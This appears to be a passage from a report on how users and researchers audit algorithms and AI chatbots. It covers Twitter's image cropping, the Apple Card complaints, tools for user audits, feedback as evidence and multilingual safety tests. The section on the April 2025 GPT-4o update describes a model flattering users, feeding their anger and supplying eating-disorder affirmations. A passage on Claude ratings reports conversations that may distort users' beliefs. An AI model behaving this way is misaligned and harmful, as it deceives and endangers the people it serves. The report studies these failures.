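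### From noticing to a remedy

People usually notice a failure by accident. Guests on the hotel site Booking.com found one while trying to leave bad reviews. They gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything, and the site turned this into an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. On Yelp, small business owners reported that their good reviews vanished from view after they turned down a sales call about advertising.

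How widely users learn about a failure depends partly on whether they can talk to each other. Yelp had discussion forums where business owners could compare experiences. Booking.com had nothing similar, so guests put warnings in their reviews and worked mostly alone.

In the third stage, users test their own informal explanations of how the system works, which researchers call folk theories. Many business owners on Yelp believed the company was punishing businesses that didn't advertise. Others suggested that its filter was more likely to hide reviews by people who had no profile picture or wrote very short or extreme reviews. To test these theories, users looked for patterns in the hidden reviews, and some reviewers visited businesses and posted reviews to see whether the reviews would appear.

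Some claims need much more testing than others. Anyone could confirm that Booking.com turned the lowest marks into a score of 2.5 by entering those marks, and one example was enough to show that the form misrepresented what a guest had said. To show that Yelp favoured advertisers, business owners had to compare many businesses that were alike in other ways, and they never did so convincingly.

The Yelp dispute drew wide coverage and led to lawsuits, which failed for lack of evidence. Shen and colleagues report almost 700 lawsuits, but an article they cite for that number is about nearly 700 complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency. The Booking.com guests had proved their point but got little attention. Even so, the site later lowered its minimum score to 1 and let guests set the overall score themselves, and Shen and colleagues think the guests' efforts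 probably contributed.

### Twitter's cropping tool

The best-documented everyday audit began in September 2020, when the researcher Colin Madland posted a picture on Twitter to show that the video-call service Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. The picture showed the two men side by side, but Twitter's preview cropped it to show only Madland, who has lighter skin. Twitter chose its crops with a neural network that estimated which part of a picture people were most likely to look at.

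Madland swapped the two sides of the picture, and the preview still showed him, so the tool was not simply favouring one side. Another user put the US senator Mitch McConnell, who is white, at one end of a long image and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the colour of their ties, red for McConnell and blue for Obama, might explain the result, so users swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer told them that the tool did not use facial recognition, which removed one possible explanation.

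These were real experiments, in that most changed one thing at a time and anyone with an account could repeat them. Their weakness was the small number of photographs. Swapping the positions or ties of McConnell and Obama tests explanations for that pair, but it is weak evidence about other faces. People also had more reason to share a striking result than a dull one.

Twitter replied that it had tested the tool for bias before using it, and in October 2020 it described the tests. Staff joined a face from one group to a face from another, in random order, and recorded which one the tool selected. They did this 200 times for each pair of groups and found no racial or gender bias. But with 200 trials the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the tests could easily have missed a modest bias.

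Twitter's researchers found such a preference in a larger analysis published in May 2021. They compared photographs of public figures in pairs. An unbiased tool would choose each group half the time.

| Groups compared | Group the tool favoured | Difference from an even split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | Women | 8% |
| White and Black people | White people | 4% |
| White and Black women | White women | 7% |
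| White and Black men | White men | 2% |

The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, and the company's earlier checks had missed it. The bias was much smaller than the famous examples suggested. A 4% difference means that the tool favoured the white person about 54 times in 100. Even so, a tiny difference in scores could remove somebody from the preview altogether, because the tool centred the crop on the single highest-scoring point.

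In January 2019 a user noticed that Twitter's preview of an article from the news site VentureBeat cut off the heads of two women, leaving their chests in view, but not those of two men. Few people joined that audit. Twitter's researchers later tested whether the cropping tool tended to focus on women's bodies and found no general pattern. In each group, it centred about three images in 100 somewhere other than the head, typically on something like the number on a sports shirt. In direct comparisons, the tool favoured women.

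Twitter had promised in 2020 to rely less on automatic cropping. In May 2021, its phone apps began to show single photographs of standard proportions in full. The researchers concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. This remedy made sense whatever the size of the bias, because it also dealt with biases nobody had measured.

That summer Twitter published the cropping code and offered up to $3,500 for demonstrations of further harm. The winner of this bias bounty, Bogdan Kulynych, generated variations of artificial faces and found that the tool scored them higher when they looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Other prize-winning entrants reported that it tended to crop out older and disabled people, and that it favored English over Arabic script. Shen and colleagues point out that the contest relied on technical skill, but that its entrants could build on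 what ordinary users had already noticed. With the code, specialists could search the tool for failures far more thoroughly than users had.

### The Apple Card comparisons

Complaints about the Apple Card had a very different outcome. In November 2019, David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his wife had a lower credit limit than he did, and other couples then reported similar differences. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said that his own limit was ten times his wife's. The number of similar complaints seemed to many readers to prove that the card was biased against women.

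New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, and published its findings in March 2021. It interviewed people who had complained and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York State. It found no evidence that the bank had unlawfully discriminated against women, either deliberately or as a side effect of its lending rules. Men and women with similar credit records had similar outcomes. In the disputed cases, the bank could cite factors such as income, existing debts and missed payments. The department did criticise the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

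The bank assessed each applicant individually, so the couples' comparisons of two people in one household were less controlled than they seemed. Spouses who file a joint tax return can still have different debts and credit histories, and one may hold a credit card account while the other is only an authorised user of it. Hansson's wife had the higher credit score, but lenders also consider other factors.

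Collecting more couples' posts would not have solved this problem, because some couples were more likely to post than others. Once the story was known, a wife with a much lower limit than her husband had a reason to complain publicly. Couples with equal limits had nothing to report, and a husband with the lower limit did not match the reported pattern. Even hundreds of complaints could therefore have come from customers of a system that treated men and women alike. Settling the question required comparing all applicants with similar finances, including those who never complained, and only the bank had those records.

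Users could investigate Twitter's image cropping more easily than a credit decision. They could swap two men's ties in a test image and run the test again within a minute, but nobody could resubmit a credit application with only the applicant's sex changed.

The department's finding was also limited to one state and to whether the bank had broken fair-lending law, so it did not establish that the card was fair. If women have shorter credit histories because their husbands held the family's accounts, a bank that treats customers with the same history alike will still give many women lower limits. Linda Lacewell, who headed the department, described the inquiry as a reminder of continuing disparities in access to credit. The complaints were also partly justified, because customers could not get a clear explanation of the bank's decisions.

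### How people decide where to look

Both episodes became famous, so they are weak evidence of what people normally do when they look for bias. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, observed 23 people looking for it. Each participant first spent about an hour on Google Images, thinking aloud. They began with searches that the researchers expected to give stereotyped results, such as images of a librarian, a thug or a wedding, and then tried to find new examples. Next, they spent 14 days keeping a diary of possible bias in any system they used. Finally, groups of three to five met in four workshops to investigate some of the diary reports.

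The diaries produced 160 reports, of which 86 came from deliberate searching and 74 from ordinary use. They covered subjects including race, gender, age, body type, disability, religion and politics. But only 77 described a problem as both harmful and connected with an algorithm.

Sometimes people began a search because they had noticed a pattern. One participant, typing "nagging", saw the word "wife" come up repeatedly in Google's suggestions. Another noticed that Facebook offered "beautiful" as a ready-made reaction only on posts that showed a woman or a pet. At other times, people looked for a prejudice they already knew about. A computer science student guessed that a search for computer scientists would show mostly men. Someone who had seen *The Help*, a film about Black domestic workers, searched for pictures of maids.

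Experience also affected what people noticed in the results. A participant who described herself as plus-size noticed that a search for a "group of people" showed little variety in body size. When a workshop discussed pictures of disability that showed mostly wheelchairs and canes, a participant recalled that search results had not helped while a child in the family was being diagnosed with autism. An auditor without such experience might easily miss these failures. DeVos and colleagues suggest assigning people to look for the kinds of bias they know, and recruiting a varied group so that fewer kinds go unexamined.

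The same knowledge could mislead them. Some participants searched for a term because they expected to find bias, saw little or no evidence of it, and still concluded that they had been right. Others took a single picture of someone from a minority as proof that the results represented everyone. One person thought the results for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Seven participants used the results as evidence about the world. One saw mostly women in pictures of a line of work and inferred that women must dominate it, so the results could not look biased to that person.

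Working in groups helped with some of this, but participants often lacked the facts they needed. In one workshop, participants examined a report that a search for "pretty ear piercings" showed only white women, and one of them wondered whether the pictures came from a company's advertisement rather than a Google search. Another group looked at a report that YouTube kept recommending game-design videos aimed at men. They wanted to know the viewer's age, gender and search history, and whether personalised advertising was switched on, but the report included none of this. They thought to ask only when filling in the final form, after a long discussion.

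The study probably overstates how readily people in general find bias, because the researchers told participants what to look for and paid them $5 for each diary report, up to $30. Twice as many women as men took part, and nobody who volunteered identified as very conservative. The study is more useful for identifying mistakes that a tool for users should help them avoid. Even experts can accept a plausible story too quickly, as in the paper's introduction, which was published a year after the New York inquiry and lists the Apple Card among the cases in which users had uncovered gender bias.

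### Tools for comparing and reporting

IndieLabel addresses the problem of small samples by predicting how a user would judge comments they haven't read. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), it needs only about 20 ratings from each user. The comments to be rated include extra ones near the borderline between toxic and harmless, where judgements are most informative. The tool takes about 30 seconds to model the user's opinions. For any topic the user chooses, a chart then shows where Perspective API, the toxicity detector under audit, differs from their predicted views. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

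IndieLabel uses the user's opinion as the standard for judging a system's answers, whereas most evaluations use the system's answer as the standard and measure whether people agree with it. Users disagree, so this doesn't produce a single correct answer. Some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others thought it should never appear. Most of the opinions in the chart are a model's predictions of what the user thinks and may be wrong, so a user should read the actual comments, as the tool allows, before reporting a pattern.

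*WeAudit* covers the whole process for systems that generate images from text. Its designers first watched 11 people search for harmful images and interviewed seven practitioners who had involved users in testing. The users often sensed that something was wrong with an image but struggled to explain the problem. The practitioners wanted to know what a user had seen, why it was harmful and to whom.

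The resulting workflow has six activities. Users explore prompts, inspect the images, reflect on how they relate to their own lives, and report what they find. Other people then discuss the report and verify it, which may lead to new prompts to explore. The website shows the results of two prompts side by side and keeps a history of earlier prompts. It also offers 50 worked examples from expert audits and shows which subjects other users have covered. On the report form, users describe what they saw, who it could harm and what a better result would look like.

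In one three-week study, 45 students at a US university tested the image generator Stable Diffusion. They did the auditing in a single 40-minute session and could use a discussion forum for the rest of the study. They submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Someone looking at one result at a time would probably miss this kind of problem.

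Ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI reviewed the reports. They said the explanations of who could be harmed were more informative than the simple preference ratings they usually collect. Several also valued comments in which other users expressed surprise, and one said these helped identify problems that might attract attention on social media. Prioritizing problems by surprise is a sensible way to avoid embarrassment, but it could give serious but familiar harms a lower priority.

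Verifying the reports was also difficult. The researchers paid 84 online workers to check whether they could understand why each report called an image harmful. On average, about 80% of the workers could. For a few reports, most workers could not see the harm although everyone on the research team could, so a majority vote would have discarded them. The researchers suspect that these reports came from people in groups poorly represented among the workers.

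The study had no comparison group without the tool, so it can't show how many of the problems the students would have found anyway. The practitioners were also imagining how they would use the reports, most of which did not concern their own products. Still, the side-by-side view and the questions on the form closely match what participants in the earlier study lacked.

### Whether suggestions narrow the search

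Examples help people start, but they also influence what people investigate next. In *WeAudit*, students who viewed more of the worked examples filed more reports for each prompt they tried. However, the heaviest users of the examples often submitted variations on them. One student viewed a comparison of professional and unprofessional hairstyles, then reported on professional and unprofessional headshots. Race and gender accounted for more than two-thirds of the labels students gave to affected groups, even though the site pointed out neglected subjects.

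A language model might avoid this repetition by giving each user a fresh suggestion. *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) combines such suggestions with a diagram of what a large set of generated images contains. If a user asks for pictures of a doctor, the diagram might branch from the doctor to clothing and then to its colour or style, with charts showing how often each feature occurs. The language model suggests more features to check and new prompts to try. In an experiment with 24 people, four of them expert auditors, participants explored more prompts, images and criteria with both the diagram and the suggestions than they did without guidance. In an earlier trial, people used the diagram as a checklist, which helped them notice things they had missed when simply looking at the pictures.

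AI assistants can help individual users try more ways of finding failures without widening the range that the group tries. In a September 2026 study of assistants for auditors, Park and colleagues asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping chatbot, spending 12 minutes with the assistants and 12 without. With help, the average student's success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the number of different strategies each student tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3. But the students as a group had already used every strategy on the researchers' list without help, so the assistants spread known strategies among more people and added no new ones.

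The count of strategies could not show whether the assistant drew students away from unusual worries of their own, because the researchers sorted attempts into 12 strategies and eight types of failure, and the assistant took its suggestions from the same lists. The students' comments suggest that this sometimes happened. Six described being steered by the suggestions, though 24 said the suggestions led them to ideas they might not have had. One student began writing prompts in the assistant's style after using a few of its suggestions. Another found them helpful only when short of ideas.

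On this evidence, suggestions probably widen the search for a beginner who is stuck and may narrow it for someone who already has a hunch. The simplest precaution would be to let people record their own concerns before they see any suggestions, but neither study tested this. Students attacking a shopping chatbot may also have had fewer personal concerns for suggestions to displace than disabled customers who depend on one.

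The assistants influenced students more after a conversation had ended. The assistant that points out failures flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, although students counted only 51 attempts as successful. Some students said it reported too much, but when it flagged a failure, students chose the same category in 96% of cases. Because students judged success with the assistant's verdict visible, the success rate may have risen partly because their judgement changed rather than because their testing improved.

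Reports written with the drafting assistant were typically about three times as long as those the students wrote unaided. Students submitted 150 of 160 drafts without changing them. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the reports when working with AI, and felt more connected to the ones written alone. An operator who reads an unchanged draft knows that a student accepted it, but can't tell whether the student would have noticed the problem or described it the same way without the assistant.

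## User feedback as audit evidence

Operators of popular AI systems receive a steady stream of ratings and complaints without having to organise an audit. This feedback should be an easy way to find failures because it comes from ordinary use, which red-teamers struggle to imitate. A thumbs-down from an unknown user proves very little by itself. Its value as evidence depends on what the user recorded with it and on how many other users had the same problem but didn't report it.

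### Four kinds of feedback

Ratings are the quickest feedback to give. A user clicks a thumb or picks a score, and the operator learns whether that person liked the answer, but not what they wanted it for or what was wrong with it. In May 2023, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT who rated an answer could also add a comment and tick boxes about its qualities. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and analysed these features. They concluded that the design encourages frequent, simple comments on how well the system performed, and discourages users from discussing problems or responding as a group. Most of their respondents were men, and more than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34, which may partly be because the researchers recruited on forums for AI developers, among other places.

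Complaints describe a problem in the user's own words. Some people post them publicly, while others tell the chatbot that it has misunderstood. According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), only a minority of users' messages contain an explicit correction. A complaint records the objection but often leaves the original goal unclear. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been a good answer to the original question. When the researchers had a language model sort complaints from real conversations, it judged that 48% would apply to anyone asking the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the 165 verdicts they checked.

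In a structured report, every user answers the same questions, as on the WeAudit form. These reports take longer to write, so operators can expect fewer of them, and they leave out problems that do not fit the form.

Donated conversations preserve everything the user and the system wrote. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) explains how two large public collections were made. For WildChat, researchers offered free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for the conversation logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models. Its conversations are shorter than WildChat's and contain more odd or poorly defined tasks, because many visitors are there to test the models. Neither collection records what happened after the conversation ended.

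### What turns feedback into evidence

User feedback can serve as audit evidence only if another person knows the user's goal, the full exchange and the outcome, and has some way to check the claim. The goal determines whether an answer was a failure. The full exchange shows whether the user gave the system the information it needed. The outcome shows whether the problem mattered, since a user may spot a wrong answer and ignore it, or act on it and lose money.

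Two comments from students who tested *MonitrLLM*, the system for community evaluations, show why the last requirement matters. One student found that some section numbers in an answer came from an old edition of a book, which anyone with the current edition can confirm. Another complained that a piece of writing "still sounded very AI", which is a fair reason to be dissatisfied but hard for anyone else to verify. Many readers would have to give their opinions before the second comment could count as evidence of a general fault.

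User complaints may reveal failures that an AI model reviewing the transcripts would miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested something close to this using real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. They had a model rewrite each disputed answer twice, once after reading the complaint and once without it. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. A small model fixed it in 53% and 26%. The researchers then took the cases where only the rewrite informed by the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model which rewrite was better. It chose the fixed one in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's.

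These percentages are less reliable than they look, because an AI judge also decided which rewrites had fixed the problem, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the same test on answers with planted errors, where the judge and the annotators agreed well. In that test, the stronger model preferred the corrected answer in 55% of the large model's cases and 81% of the small model's. So the blind spot is probably smaller than the real conversations suggest, but it is still serious, because the stronger model failed to choose the corrected answer in almost half the cases where the large model had needed the user's help.

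### The MonitrLLM pilot

The pilot of *MonitrLLM*, published in August 2026, was an attempt to collect all of this evidence together. Twenty-six students at a university in the north-eastern United States installed a browser extension and used ChatGPT as usual for two weeks. When a conversation seemed worth reflecting on, good or bad, they filled in a short form with fields for a description of the conversation, its purpose, how it went, a link to the full text, and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. They could review or delete their reports at any time. In return, they entered a raffle for one of six $50 gift cards.

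The students submitted 206 reports. Twelve had dead links, which left 194 reports from 25 students. Two researchers read each student's notes and then the conversation, and counted a failure only if the notes or the rating indicated that the student had not achieved the goal. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet the researchers counted 45 failures, a rate the paper gives as 23.1%.

Most of these failures would not have shown up in the ratings alone. Only 12 conversations received a 1 or a 2, so at least 33 of the 45 failures had a rating of 3 or higher. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4, and wrote that the answers were helpful but wrong about 10% of the time, including in some of the citations. Nothing in the transcript suggested a failure. In 11 other cases the student was clearly dissatisfied, but the researchers could not work out why, even with the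 notes and the transcript.

The failure rate does not show how common failures are, because the students chose which conversations to report. They may have left out dull successes or embarrassing failures, and they could not report errors they had not noticed. All of them attended one university, and a few frequent contributors could have strongly influenced the results. The researchers suggest adding an option to collect a random sample of conversations alongside the volunteered ones, which would show how far the selection distorts the rate. Because the researchers wrote the form and the failure categories themselves, the pilot was a user-engaged audit by the definitions used here. Other groups can change the form to suit their own questions.

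In this pilot, students reported failure in 30.0% of conversations in which they sent at least one follow-up message, 2.5 times the 12.0% rate for single-turn conversations. Operators sometimes treat a long conversation as a sign that the user is engaged, so they could mistake some of these failures for engagement.

One possible explanation is that hard tasks both need more messages and fail more often. The paper gives both rates for four kinds of task, which make up 90 of the 194 conversations:

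| Kind of task | Conversations | With a follow-up | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding and debugging | 25 | 80.0% | 32.0% |
| Writing and editing | 26 | 69.2% | 26.9% |
| Planning and advice | 26 | 69.2% | 11.5% |
| Brainstorming | 13 | 30.8% | 15.4% |

Coding fits this explanation, but planning does not, because students followed up on planning answers as often as on writing answers but reported far fewer failures. If follow-ups made no difference and each kind of task failed at its own rate, a rough calculation across these four kinds gives a failure rate of about 23% for multi-turn conversations and 20% for single-turn ones. That gap is much smaller than the one between 30% and 12%, so the kind of task probably explains little of the larger gap.

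Differences in difficulty within each kind of task could explain a good deal more. A missing bracket and a bug that takes all afternoon both count as coding, and the pilot didn't measure how hard each task was. Failure may also make a conversation longer. If the first answer misses the point, the student writes again to fix it, and some fixes don't work. One student gave up on a coding problem because it "was too much work to continue troubleshooting". An auditor could therefore use length to decide which conversations to read first, but should not count long conversations as failures or assume that the length caused them.

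### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A much larger case shows what can happen when an operator relies on ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic (excessively flattering or agreeable). Besides praising users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

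The fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the company knew before the launch. Its automated tests generally looked good. It had also compared the ratings, choices and usage of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, and the people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. The company launched the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

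Ratings may also have helped cause the problem. OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers by several measures, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included new ways of using memory and more recent data.

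The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. If training teaches a model to please the people who give those ratings, a trial that relies on them is likely to make the model look improved.

Complaints contained information that the ratings lacked. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, which it supplied. Readers could see what the user had asked for and why the answer was dangerous, and could try something similar. One such post only points to a possible problem to investigate, but when many people post and repeat such tests, their work comes close to an everyday audit.

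OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after watching early usage and user feedback, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up, but neither account shows how much the public complaints contributed beyond the company's own monitoring. User feedback probably helped cause the fault, when OpenAI trained on ratings, and also helped detect it, when users described what they had seen.

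Research on another chatbot supports the idea that people approve of some answers that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They used a language model to flag conversations in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower than average where users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify those cases.

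People cannot mark down an answer for an error they haven't recognised, so a lack of thumbs-down ratings is weak evidence that a system is not misleading its users. Sharma and colleagues also used a standard preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, to pick among Claude's answers to 360 invented prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not substantially change the share that could disempower the user, so the study did not show that training on human preferences must make a model worse in this way.

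### When each user sees a different system

Other users could recognise the flattery in GPT-4o because many of them were getting it, but a fault in a personalised system may appear for only one person. Many chatbots now adapt their answers to a user's earlier conversations, stated preferences or search history, so two people may get different answers to the same question. Most tests of language models use a copy with no memory of any user.

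In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared the answers chatbots gave in users' own accounts with those from memoryless versions of the same models. They recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 of Google's Gemini in the United States, had them paste the same 13 prompts into their accounts, and gave those prompts to the memoryless versions. When asked to recommend companies, the memoryless versions named Tesla 93% of the time, while the versions in users' accounts named it 35% of the time. On one multiple-choice medical question, users' accounts produced all four possible answers, including some that never appeared in the memoryless tests.

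A more varied list of companies isn't necessarily worse, and the researchers deliberately chose test questions that the models already answered inconsistently. The chat products may also have differed from the memoryless versions in other ways, such as their built-in instructions, so personalisation may not account for the whole gap. The study still shows that an auditor cannot assume a clean test account will reproduce what a user saw.

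Simulated users can help auditors find possible failures. When Wang and colleagues gave a model a written profile of an imaginary user before each question, its recommendations varied even more than those in real accounts. But such tests can't show how common each failure is unless the profiles match the real population.

The person concerned may be the only one who can see such a failure, and may still not recognise it. Someone who gets worse job suggestions than a neighbour has no reason to complain unless they see the neighbour's. People who see the same answer may also disagree about it. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that auditors often treat members of a demographic group as if they all experienced harm alike and never changed their views. A user might at first welcome suggestions of food from their own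 culture and later find them stereotyped.

Cha argues that having a system learn what each person objects to would place most of the work on the people it serves worst. Those whose tastes and values match its defaults would rarely need to correct it, while others would have to do so repeatedly and might have to reveal their religion, income or health to explain why an answer was wrong, with no guarantee that the correction would work. Cha proposes letting people mark a harmful answer as it occurs, explain why only if they want to, and adopt or reject descriptions that others have already written. This would reduce the effort for each person, but the proposal comes from a position paper and nobody has yet tested it.

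Personalisation also makes reports harder to check. A transcript shows the conversation but not necessarily what the system had stored about the user. A careful report would therefore note the date and whether memory was on. The user could also repeat the question several times with memory off. If the problem disappears, personalisation is a likely cause, and if it persists, other users may well have it too.

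### Why report counts do not show prevalence

Even perfectly documented reports would not show how common a failure is, because some people are more likely to report than others, as with the Apple Card. Suppose a chatbot has a million users in two groups, and no user experiences more than one failure.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of users who experience a failure | 1% | 5% |
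| Failures | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of failures that users report | 1% | 0.2% |
| Reports | 90 | 10 |
| Reports per 10,000 users | 1 | 1 |

The system fails people in Group B five times as often as people in Group A. Group B makes up 10% of the users and experiences 36% of the failures, but it sends only 10% of the reports. The number of reports per user is the failure rate multiplied by the reporting rate, and Group B's reporting rate is one-fifth of Group A's, so the two differences cancel out. An operator looking at the reports would therefore see no sign that the system treats the groups differently. An operator that started with the problems that had the most reports would also fix Group A's first.

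The operator could recover the 9,000 and 5,000 failures by dividing each group's reports by its reporting rate, but it would rarely know those rates. A better method is to check a random sample of each group's use, whether or not anyone complained. Among 1,000 users from each group, the operator should find about 10 failures in Group A and 50 in Group B. Outside auditors usually can't draw such a sample. They can recruit people from both groups to try the same tasks, though volunteers may not be typical of either group. The ten reports from Group B can still help the operator decide what to look for in the sample.

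The same problem affects comparisons over time. In the Claude ratings, the share of potentially disempowering conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether users' behaviour had changed or different people had started leaving ratings. As models improve, users may also report fewer simple errors, so other problems would make up a larger share of the feedback even if they had not become more common.

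The reporting rates in the example are invented, but there is good evidence that some language groups are nearly absent from voluntary data. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared their languages with estimates for internet users worldwide. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations but 25.9% of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8% of the conversations and 19.4% of users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared in one conversation, although their speakers together make up about 14% of internet users.

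This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of volunteering alone. Internet users differ from AI users, and some people who speak Hindi or Arabic at home may choose to write to a chatbot in English. Zahra and colleagues also did not measure how often each group reports a failure. But with only one conversation in Hindi, an auditor could learn almost nothing about how well the models serve people who write in Hindi, however many English conversations the collection contains.

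Researchers can narrow the evidence further when they analyse it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only English conversations because people had to annotate them, so their findings about the value of complaints may not hold in other languages. An operator could do better by checking its own logs to see which languages people write in and having fluent speakers review a random sample of conversations in each.

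## Language and cultural failures found by speakers

An operator that gets almost no feedback in Hindi could instead use a benchmark, a test that scores a model's answers to fixed questions. Benchmarks now exist for more than 200 languages, but most of their content was originally in English, and speakers keep finding failures that it doesn't cover.

### Why translated tests miss failures

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 sets of test material. With each language in each set counted separately, 56% of the material was translated from English, 36% was written by native authors, and the rest was partly adapted.

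Translating one set of test questions into dozens of languages takes little work, but the test still covers only what an English speaker thought to ask. BBQ, a common benchmark for social bias, has nine categories chosen for their relevance to the United States, so even an accurate Hindi translation would have no category for caste. Translated sentences also often sound unnatural, so a model may do well on the test and then struggle with the way people actually talk.

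A translated test can also make a model look worse or better than it is. Some common scoring methods compare the wording of an answer with a reference answer, so a good answer may score poorly in a language with many word endings or no standard spelling. When a model's training data included the English test, the model may do well on the translation even if it is weak in the target language.

Many languages have hardly any safety tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues found only about 25 combinations of a language and a safety or toxicity test set, nearly all in languages with plenty of digital text. The 160 languages with the least digital text were typically tested on one to three kinds of task, usually including translation or classifying short texts.

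A translated test is still better than no test. Gaikwad's translated requests drew unsafe answers from a model that had given no unsafe answers in English. Tests written by native speakers reflect local life more accurately, but each tends to cover only a few languages.

### Filters that judge by vocabulary

Many operators use automated filters, trained mostly on English examples, to identify harmful messages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that such filters rely too much on a message's words and too little on what the message does. Such a filter can block a community's harmless speech because it resembles abuse, and also miss abuse in the same community when it uses words the filter wasn't trained to recognize.

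Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which models trained on common hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Human labellers called fewer tweets offensive when told which dialect a tweet was probably in. The models had therefore learned some of their errors from people who misread the dialect.

Sabadin and colleagues then tested five openly available systems, ranging from a keyword list to two recent AI filters, in eleven languages. They used public test cases that pair hateful messages with harmless ones that look similar, such as the same slur used as an insult and in solidarity. A system met the standard in a language if it separated the two kinds of message about as well as a single native speaker. The systems fell short in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

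More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but still scored close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi typed in the Latin alphabet. People in multilingual societies routinely write one language in another's script or switch languages mid-sentence, but most safety tests contain no such text.

Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, an online-safety company, but the test cases are public, so others can repeat the work. This technical test found the failures because native speakers helped write the cases. The conclusions also depend on which errors the tester reports. A filter that flags almost nothing in some language will rarely block a harmless message there, so a report that counts only wrongly blocked messages can make the worst-served language look the most fairly treated.

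The STAR study suggested that outsiders can also be poor judges of the answers. Earlier work by Hall and colleagues found that raters from outside a region were more likely than locals to accept exaggerated pictures of it as representative. Yet only 8 of the 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined gave details such as where the people who labelled the data came from.

### Singapore's 2024 challenge

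In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies met in Singapore to look for cultural bias in language models. They came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. The organisers were Humane Intelligence and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that regulates and promotes Singapore's digital economy. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports the results.

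In online workshops beforehand, the participants helped decide what to look for by giving examples of prejudice in their own countries and voting on which kinds mattered most. IMDA's starting list drew on BBQ. The Indian participants added caste, and the Vietnamese participants pointed out that age prejudice in Vietnam tends to favour older people over the young. The organisers settled on four broad categories and a fifth for anything particular to one country. The participants had more say than those at DEF CON or in the ARIA pilot, but IMDA had chosen bias as the subject and set the scoring rules, so the exercise was still user-engaged.

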